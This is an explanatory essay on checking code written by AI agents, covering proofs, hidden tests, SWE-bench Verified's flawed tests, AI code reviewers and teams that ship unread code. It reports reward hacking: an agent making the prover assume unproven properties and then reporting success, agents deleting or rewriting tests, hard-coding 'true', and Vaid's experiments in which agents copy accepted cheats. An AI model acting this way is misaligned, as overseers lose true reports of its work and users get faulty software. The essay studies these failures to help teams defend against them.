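Philipp's software still contained defects after the prover had accepted it. His agent wrote part of SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. The standard requires the program to combine several values in a fixed order to produce an encryption key, but the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order as a property to prove. The two computers appeared to connect normally, and the mistake was discovered only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation that used the correct order.

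In FrodoKEM, the agent encoded two bits at a time, which is right for the smallest version of the algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded again, and the tests for the smallest version passed. Published test values for the larger versions revealed the error.

Both checks worked because their expected results came from outside the agent's own work. An engineer can similarly check a sorting function by comparing its output with that of a trusted library function on thousands of random lists. This needs a reliable reference, which most new features don't have.

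### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is passing a check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model according to a score. Examples include returning stored answers to the sorting tests and deleting a failing test.

Agents can get around proofs too. In an early version of one cryptographic module, Philipp's agent couldn't prove some of the required properties, so it added a command that made the prover assume them and then reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent later avoided other proofs by marking sections of code as outside the prover's scope. Philipp couldn't ban these markings because some code legitimately needs them, so a person still had to check where the agent used them.

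Bursuc and colleagues therefore scanned every answer for known ways to get past the proof checker, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. They also prevented models from replacing the specification with one that is always true. Ye and colleagues copied only the sections that agents were allowed to write into a fresh version of each project before grading it, so changes to the specifications had no effect.

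Even without cheating, an agent that writes both the code and the tests weakens the evidence, because both may share the same mistaken assumption. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of changes that contain a fault, and c the share of those faults that the tests catch. If the tests never reject correct code, then:

probability of a fault after passing = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)]

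Suppose one change in five is faulty. If independent tests catch 80% of the faults, a change that passes has about a 5% chance of being faulty. If the tests share most of the agent's mistaken assumptions and catch only 10%, the chance is about 18%, barely lower than the 20% before testing. Adding more tests based on the same assumptions would hardly help.

### Tests the agent cannot see or change

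The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of the agent's reach. Blocking edits stops the agent from deleting or weakening those tests, and hiding them also stops it from writing code that merely returns the expected answers. For this reason, Bursuc and colleagues withheld the unit tests that accompanied some of their tasks.

An agent still needs some visible tests so that it can see failures and correct them. A team can give it one set and keep another hidden on a separate system, running the hidden tests only when the agent submits its change. The hidden set should come from a person or another source that doesn't share the agent's reading of the task. An agent that gets a detailed report each time a hidden test fails can gradually work out what the test contains, so the team needs to limit these reports or replace the tests from time to time.

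Hidden tests can also reject good work. FrontierCode's task writers checked their tests for both kinds of error. Each writer acted as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the expected one and checked that it passed. A software team could do the same with its own tests before trusting them to approve an agent's changes.

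### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to write good hidden tests. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent sees the problem description and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's change solves the problem without breaking other features. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

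OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions because of details such as a function's name. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

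OpenAI chose these problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If models can pass those only by already knowing the expected fix, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Models did sometimes know the expected fix. The problems and their solutions were public, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the project's release notes. The model could not see the tests while it worked, but during training it had seen what they would require. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's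 *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

A company's private tests are less exposed to this problem because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. They can still be too narrow or too wide.

### Code that works but that a maintainer would reject

A change that rightly passes its tests may still not be good enough to merge. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models with high benchmark scores often produced changes that maintainers would not accept.

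FrontierCode was designed to measure this difference. Its tasks come from open-source projects, and experienced developers who maintain those projects spent more than 40 hours on each one. Besides running tests, the grader checks whether the agent changed more than it needed to and whether the code follows the project's conventions. A language model judges some of the less clear-cut qualities. The developers decided which requirements were essential, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

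One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The solution failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function an essential requirement.

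Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes doing what a competent engineer would do without being told. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the code and the same fault exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

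Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the scores that Anthropic published in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The models didn't all run under the same conditions. For example, Fable used its second-highest effort setting, while Carbon used a medium one. At its highest setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 a task and scored lower than at its second-highest.

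Fable's 49.1% is a score, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution that meets every essential requirement can still lose points for lesser faults, so the share that passed must be at least as high as the score. The agents also worked without an engineer to correct them along the way. Still, the best models have a lot of room for improvement on work that maintainers consider realistic, and a team that checks only whether tests pass will miss many of the faults that FrontierCode penalises.

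### Evidence from staged release and monitoring

Some faults appear only when real people use the software. In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares its results with those of the old version, and then extends or withdraws the release. The team can also run the new code on real inputs without showing users the results, which is a safe way to compare two sorting functions.

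How quickly a staged release reveals a fault depends on how often the fault occurs and how many people use the feature. If a fault affects a share p of uses, independently of one another, the chance that it occurs at least once in N uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the app with the credits feature handles 500 purchases a day and sends 10% of them to the new version. If one customer in 50 uses a different email address for payment, it takes about 150 purchases on the new version, or three days, to have a 95% chance of including such a customer. For a fault that affects one purchase in 1,000, the same chance takes about 3,000 purchases, or two months. A company with millions of users can get this evidence in minutes, but a small one may not get it before the next change arrives.

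The team also has to notice the fault when it occurs. When a customer's credits go missing, the software doesn't crash. The payment succeeds, the page loads, and a monitor that counts error messages shows nothing unusual. To catch the bug, the team needs a monitor that compares the credits customers have bought with the credits added to their accounts. Somebody has to think of that check, as with the rule for a property test.

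Users can report problems that nobody thought to check for. If the company first gives its sorted customer list to five salespeople, one of them will probably soon complain that "de Souza" is in the wrong place. This is validation, and it does little harm here, but relying on it is much riskier when the first failure could do lasting damage, such as deleting customers' data. Some security faults may never produce a complaint. Philipp points out that a cryptographic program can return the right answer every time and still reveal a secret key through tiny differences in how long it takes. He had to build a separate automatic check for this, because neither a proof of correct results nor an ordinary test would detect it.

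## Agents that review other agents' code

A reviewer can notice faults that no test or specification covers, and teams short of human reviewers now give much of the reviewing to a second agent. According to GitHub figures cited in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

### What an automated reviewer sees and returns

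*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tools usually work. When someone opens a pull request, the tool collects the changed lines, the code around them, and information about the wider repository, such as which parts depend on which. A language model looks for problems in this material. Some tools then filter out likely false alarms and rank the remaining findings by severity. The result appears on the pull request as a summary, comments on particular lines, or both.

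Anthropic's reviewer runs several agents on each pull request. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks the findings against how the code behaves.

Teams differ in how much power they give the reviewer. Anthropic's tool only comments, and people still decide whether to merge. A stricter reviewer acts as a gate, blocking a change until somebody deals with the objection. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a harness from Trust My Bot, where Shen and Zhang work, that gates every push to the shared repository. A team can also let the reviewer approve changes by itself, as the company that He and colleagues studied began to do. A false alarm in a comment takes a developer a few minutes to deal with, while at a gate it holds up good work. A missed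 defect does the most harm when the reviewer can approve changes, because nobody looks at them afterwards.

### How many defects automated reviewers find

The largest of the recent tests is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by Yang, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft (2026). They collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found later. Each agent reviewed the original pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if one of its five top-ranked comments identified the bug.

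| Model | Found, of bugs that human reviewers caught | Found, of bugs that escaped human review | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | $0.24 |

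Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 came out five months apart, so reviewers are improving quickly. But these figures probably overstate how many defects an agent would find in everyday use. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found, which are likely to be the hardest to find. Yang and colleagues also ran four of the models on 800 tasks from two proprietary repositories at a large company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 22.8% in the company's code.

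Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed source code, tests and configuration. When they missed a bug, they had usually opened the file containing it. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports lower rates, with the best systems finding about a third of 174 known defects. Those systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and the original reviewers had missed all of the defects, so the result is roughly in line with Opus 4.6's 36.4% on escaped bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although the models used as judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how useful its comments are could therefore miss how few defects it finds.

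An agent that acts as a gate has to accept or reject the whole change. Shen and colleagues tested this with 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All of them passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers were three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, and they could run the code. All nine combinations accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, accepting 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejecting 2 of the 35 correct ones.

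Suppose 100 patches reach this reviewer and 17 are wrong, which is about the error rate among Django patches that pass the usual tests. The reviewer would reject roughly 9 of the wrong patches and 5 of the correct ones. About 8 of the 86 patches it accepts would still be wrong, so 91% of accepted patches would be correct, up from 83% before review. The reviewer rejects only 6% of correct patches, but correct patches are so much more common than wrong ones that more than a third of its rejections would be false alarms.

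The reviewers may be somewhat better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them.

### False alarms and ignored comments

Models vary widely in how much correct code they reject. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matching pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A reviewer can miss few bugs by rejecting most of the code it sees, so a team needs to know both how many bugs it misses and how much correct code it rejects.

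The instructions can change this balance. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts, such as those asking a model to explain its verdict and propose a fix, can lead it to find faults in correct code. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for more comprehensive reviews, the share of bugs it found rose by nearly 6 percentage points, but the average number of comments also rose, from 2.8 to 4.7. They didn't measure how many of the extra comments were wrong.

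Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This figure comes from the vendor and would miss any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking.

Studies of companies more often count how many comments developers resolve. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports a rate near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which flags departures from the company's written coding practices. Neither rate measures how many problems developers fixed, since a developer can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything. Yang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same deployment at Beko. Pull requests there took longer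 on average to close, and developers complained of faulty and irrelevant comments.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than it seems to

If one reviewer misses 20% of defects, adding another that is equally good might seem to reduce the misses to 20% of 20%, or 4%. This is right only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. In general, if each misses a share p of defects and their misses have correlation r, then:

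share that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the share of defects both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how far the misses coincide. A correlation of 0 means one reviewer's miss doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same defects.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 45% |
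|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |

If each reviewer misses 20% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 60% of the defects that got past the first (12% out of 20%), which is three times its overall miss rate.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated simply because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all defects are so obvious that no reviewer misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the rest. Each then misses 20% of all defects, and both miss 16% of the harder half (40% × 40%), or 8% of all defects. That is twice the 4% (20% × 20%) expected if their misses were independent across all defects, and it gives a correlation of 0.25.

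Two copies of a model also have the same training, so they share many mistaken assumptions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the problem is worst when the reviewer has no specification, because it then has only the code itself to check the code against.

Some models are much worse than others at catching their own errors. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether they had preserved its behaviour. They approved 31.7% of the 262 conversions in which they had not. Five models approved almost none of their own errors, while five approved between 20% and 100%. Using a fresh session of the same model as the reviewer may satisfy a rule that authors can't approve their own work, but the reviewer's errors still won't be independent of the author's.

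### What may lower the correlation

One remedy is to have a different model review the code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by the Claude model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. In the mixed pair, the Claude model missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including the same 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

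GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair in Song's data did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The study was also small, it matched findings to errors automatically, and its material was in Korean and only a third of it was code. Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. Combining three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average detection rate from 57.3% to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. Both combinations cost about three and a half times as much as a single review.

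The reviewer's ability matters too, especially if it can change the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another revised them without running any code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the pass rate on hidden tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the rate rose to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer fixed 3 solutions and broke 13.

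Giving the reviewer different information may also help. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated that it worked as intended. A team could withhold the author's explanations and instead supply the original ticket, the specification and notes on past bugs. In the credits feature, for example, a note about the earlier email bug would give the reviewer a reason to object if an agent repeated it.

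A reviewer can also gather new evidence by running the code. In one task, Claude Opus 5 built a small test program to prove that a required file was missing from the finished software, a bug that some other models overlooked. But across Yang and colleagues' tests, agents ran code in only 8% of their turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Running code helps only if the reviewer chooses an input that exposes the bug.

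### How one accepted cheat spreads

Flawed code that a team has already accepted can mislead later agents. In another of Yang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Agents that write code can follow bad examples in a similar way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code in this way to make the faulty test pass.

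Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared file of its teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check marked that code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid told lone agents in a single sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so.

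Rejecting cheating code did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw this code still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted label as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows them a way to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not labeled as accepted in the shared file, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

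Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model Vaid tested, though its size varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A coding team resembles this setting in some ways. Agents read a repository's existing code to learn how the project does things, and somebody has already accepted the code that was merged. Real projects also contain tests that reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. But Vaid's agents worked on the same problem as their teammates and could reuse the method immediately, which an agent with a new ticket usually can't do. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would start in a real fleet.

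Starting each task in a fresh session may offer some protection against repeated cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. Reversing a bad acceptance helps less. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. A team that merges a known hack and plans to clean it up later therefore risks other agents copying it in the meantime. Keeping rejected attempts out of the agents' shared context might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

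### Using automated review to direct human attention

The case for automated review is strongest where the alternative is no review. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can examine every change within minutes. At the company He and colleagues studied, many pull requests got no human review, and for those even an agent that misses half the bugs would be an improvement. Anthropic says that the share of its pull requests with substantial review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its review tool. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

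Agents and people also tend to notice different things. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better at catching hard-to-maintain code, and agents at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs, and adding Claude Opus 5's comments would have raised that share to 82.1%.

That total holds only if people review just as well with an agent's comments in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated reviews drew expert developers' attention to the places the tool had flagged. The developers found more problems of low severity but no more of high severity, and they saved no time. Reviewers could guard against this by forming their own view of an important change before they open the agent's comments.

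An agent can also help a team decide what to read first. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort batches of incoming pull requests for his open-source projects, which he says has changed how he spends his time. An agent might put a change to the credits feature first because it affects payments, and a spelling correction last. It can also suggest where to look within a change. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when agents found the bug, it was among their first three comments 89% of the time.

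A review that finds nothing is a weaker guide, because the agent also passes many faulty changes. Sorting changes by the damage they could do is safer than sorting them by whether the agent objected. A team can estimate what the agent misses by having people review a random sample of the changes it passed. Pereira and colleagues advise using these agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged. Yang and colleagues would let agents work without a person only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

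## Whether a human must read the code before it ships

Tests and agent reviewers both miss some faulty changes, so a team has to decide which changes a person should read before release. Some projects require a person to read every line. Some engineers read only the changes that could do serious harm, and a few teams have stopped requiring anyone to read the code.

### Reading every line

LLVM is an open-source project that provides the core of many compilers, including those for Swift and Rust. Its AI policy lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review everything the tool generates before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author and should be able to answer questions about the change. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, except for one bot that maintains some build files.

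The rule exists mainly because unread code burdens maintainers. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort from the project than the change is worth. Software Mansion's *Going 10x*, a guide to running several agents, applies the same principle within a team and tells engineers to review code themselves before asking colleagues to review it.

Someone who uses many agents can still read every change. James Russo leads an engineering team at HeyGen, which makes video tools. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026) describes having five to ten sessions open at once and reading each diff as usual. Some of those sessions are for documents or data analysis, and Russo has the agents split large jobs into pull requests small enough to review. Russo criticises agents for adding changes on top of old code that needs reorganising. Tests wouldn't normally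 reveal this, because the software still works.

### Reading according to risk

In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) would decide task by task whether a human must read the code before it ships. A "dark factory" is a development process that ships code no person has read. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, traces the name to factories so automated that they can run with the lights off.

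Osmani would let agents work this way only where a machine can check the result easily and often, and the check is hard to fake. He wants people to keep reading changes to login systems, billing and public interfaces, where a mistake is serious and a person may be the only one to notice it. He would also move some of the reading earlier, so that an engineer reviews a 200-line plan before an agent turns it into 2,000 lines of code. His *Agentic Engineering* set a stricter standard, which required an engineer to review every diff.

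Willison has ended up in a similar position. He no longer reads every line, and skips code such as simple web endpoints that run a database query and return the results. He has also become less impressed by thorough tests and documentation, because an agent can produce both in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks.

### StrongDM's software factory

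StrongDM makes software that controls who can access a company's systems. In July 2025, its co-founder Justin McCarthy started a three-person AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

The team soon found that tests were not enough. Agents passed narrow tests with functions that just returned "true", and they could rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore began to write scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. A language model judges the outcome of each run through a scenario. The team's main measure, called satisfaction, is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working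 until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing.

To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of six services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. An imitation could be built on the same mistaken assumptions as the product. To guard against this, Taylor aimed for full compatibility with the popular public code libraries that programs use to connect to the real services (quoted in Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*).

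Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of its coding agent, the imitation services and a swarm of simulated testers running through scenarios. The team was using these to build software that manages users' permissions across several services, and he was surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) similarly objects that a security team has come to regard human review as an obstacle when it should be a safeguard. The satisfaction measure doesn't resolve this concern, because although a score of 99% would be excellent for many products, the remaining 1% of runs might include one in which a dismissed employee can still log in.

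The team has released some of its work, including a program of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversation histories. But McCarthy doesn't report a defect rate, a count of security incidents or a comparison with reviewed code, so the account shows that a small team can work this way but not how safe the result is. Working this way may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him much less at that price. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, reports that another security company finished buying StrongDM in March 2026, but the sale of a whole company is little evidence about code from one small team.

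Chauhan (2026), in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, gives more cautious advice to other teams. Routine work can run unattended, but risky work should stop at a checkpoint and wait for a person, for example to review the plan before the agent writes any code. Each finished change should come with a failing run from before the fix, a passing run from after it, and a note of any remaining uncertainty. The agent must also be free to finish without changing anything, because an agent that has to produce a fix may invent a bug. Chauhan and Osmani would both involve a person when the stakes are high. The main difference is that Osmani would often have that person read the code as well as judge the plan and the evidence.

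### OpenAI's experiment

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a larger experiment at OpenAI. Three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and built a product without writing any code by hand. Five months later, the team had grown to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the repository held about a million lines. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. The team estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

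That comes to about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that this later rose to 70 a week, but gives the earlier figure as 3.5 a week. Only the daily figure fits 1,500 pull requests from so few people, so output per engineer probably rose about fourfold rather than the twentyfold that Tessl's figures imply.

The team put much of its effort into automatic checks. For each change, Codex could start a separate copy of the product, operate it through a browser, and record one video of the bug and another of the fix. Custom checks rejected code that broke the architecture's rules, for example by making one layer depend on another it wasn't allowed to use. Other agents then reviewed the change, and Codex revised it until they approved it.

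In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that the agent writing the code initially acted on every comment from the reviewing agents, so it never finished revising some changes. The team told the reviewers to lean towards merging and allowed the writing agent to reject or postpone their suggestions. This kept the work moving but made the reviewers' approval weaker evidence that a change was sound.

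People could review pull requests but didn't have to. By April 2026, they did most of their reviewing after changes were merged into the main codebase. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that merging before review would be irresponsible in a team that produces little. But the engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code, until they had written enough rules for background agents to do most of the cleanup.

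Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years, or where human judgement helps most. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in their own tools. Like McCarthy, he gives no defect rate, and his employer sells the agent he used.

A less successful attempt suggests that five months may be too short a test. Osmani reports that Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated software factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. Horthy's team may have had weaker checks than OpenAI's, and neither case had a comparison group. A response to Lopopolo on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct human input to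 where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

### Three premises for leaving code unread

The argument for shipping unread code has three premises: people catch few defects when they face this much code, other evidence catches more, and a team can reverse whatever gets through. How well they hold depends on the change. Suppose agents make three changes to the app that sells credits:

- The first renames the "Buy credits" button to "Add credits".
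- The second gives a 10% discount on purchases over $50.
- The third is a database migration, a change to how the app stores its data. It replaces the email address on each purchase record with a permanent user ID, then deletes the addresses.

**People catch few defects at this volume.** The company that He and colleagues studied supports this premise, since its reviewers approved much of the extra code without comment. But a high volume of code doesn't make each change hard to review. A reviewer can check the new button text in seconds. The discount might be 20 lines long, and someone with time to think could work through a few purchases by hand. A migration script is often short too, and most teams run few of them. A reviewer who skipped the hundreds of changes like the button would have more time for the discount and the migration, so high volume justifies reading selectively rather than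 reading nothing.

**Other evidence catches more mistakes than reading the code.** A screenshot would reveal almost anything that could go wrong with the button. A program can test the discount at every price from one cent to $1,000, and will find a mistake at exactly $50 more reliably than a tired reader. It can't check whether the $50 is supposed to include tax, but a person can find that out from the specification without reading the code. The team can rehearse the migration on a recent copy of the real data and count the purchases left without an owner. This would expose old accounts with no user ID, which somebody reading the script might never think of.

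Reading the code can still be worthwhile if it catches something the other checks miss. Suppose the migration script deletes the email addresses without first confirming that it has saved the new IDs. The rehearsal succeeds, but on the real database the connection drops halfway through, and the app's records no longer show who bought what. A careful reader could have noticed the missing check.

**Errors can be reversed.** The team can restore the old button text or discount code in minutes. But restoring the discount code doesn't refund customers who paid too much, and the company probably can't collect from those who paid too little. The migration is harder to reverse, because restoring the old script doesn't bring back the deleted addresses. Restoring a backup would, but the team would then have to recover every purchase made since the backup.

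Engineers can often make a migration safer by splitting it into steps. The team could add the user IDs, run the app on them for a month while keeping the addresses, and then delete the addresses only if nothing has gone wrong. Until the addresses are deleted, the team can undo almost any mistake.

The case for leaving code unread is therefore strong for the button. For the discount, it depends on a clear specification and on catching errors before many customers have paid. It fails for the migration in its original form, because one mistake could do permanent damage.

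### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule turns these judgements into a comparison of costs. A review pays when:

defect probability × detection rate × cost of the defect > cost of the review

Suppose a change to the payment code has a 2% chance of containing a defect, a reviewer would catch half of such defects, and a defect that reached customers would cost $20,000. The review is worth 2% × 50% × $20,000 = $200 on average. Half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $50, so the team should do the review if it takes that long. A change to the wording of a page might have a 0.5% chance of containing a defect, and that defect might cost $500. The review is then worth 0.5% × 50% × $500 = $1.25, which pays for 45 seconds of reading.

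The probability should be the chance that a defect remains after all the other checks, and the detection rate should be the share of those remaining defects that the reviewer finds. This can change whether a review is worthwhile. If a reviewer finds half of all defects but only a tenth of those that get past the tests, reviewing the payment code is worth 2% × 10% × $20,000 = $40, which is less than it costs.

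An average can also be misleading when the worst outcome is very bad. If a mistake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million, a review that would catch it half the time is worth $500 on average. But a small company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably pay much more. The rule also leaves out what a reviewer learns about the code, and it assumes that whoever saves the time also deals with the mistakes. In an open-source project, a contributor can save an hour by not reading the code and leave the maintainers to deal with the consequences, which is why LLVM requires contributors to read it themselves.

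Teams rarely know what a defect would cost, but they can calculate the cost above which review is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this the break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra defects in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when a defect takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. In the payment example, skipping the review saves $50 and lets through one extra defect in every hundred changes (2% × 50%), so the break-even cost is $50/0.01 = $5,000. The team then only has to judge whether a payment defect is likely to cost more than that.

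### What over-trust costs

The title of Lijo's paper refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat, so he gave it up. Gilbreth counted what he lost as well as what he saved, which Lijo says studies of AI-assisted work often fail to do.

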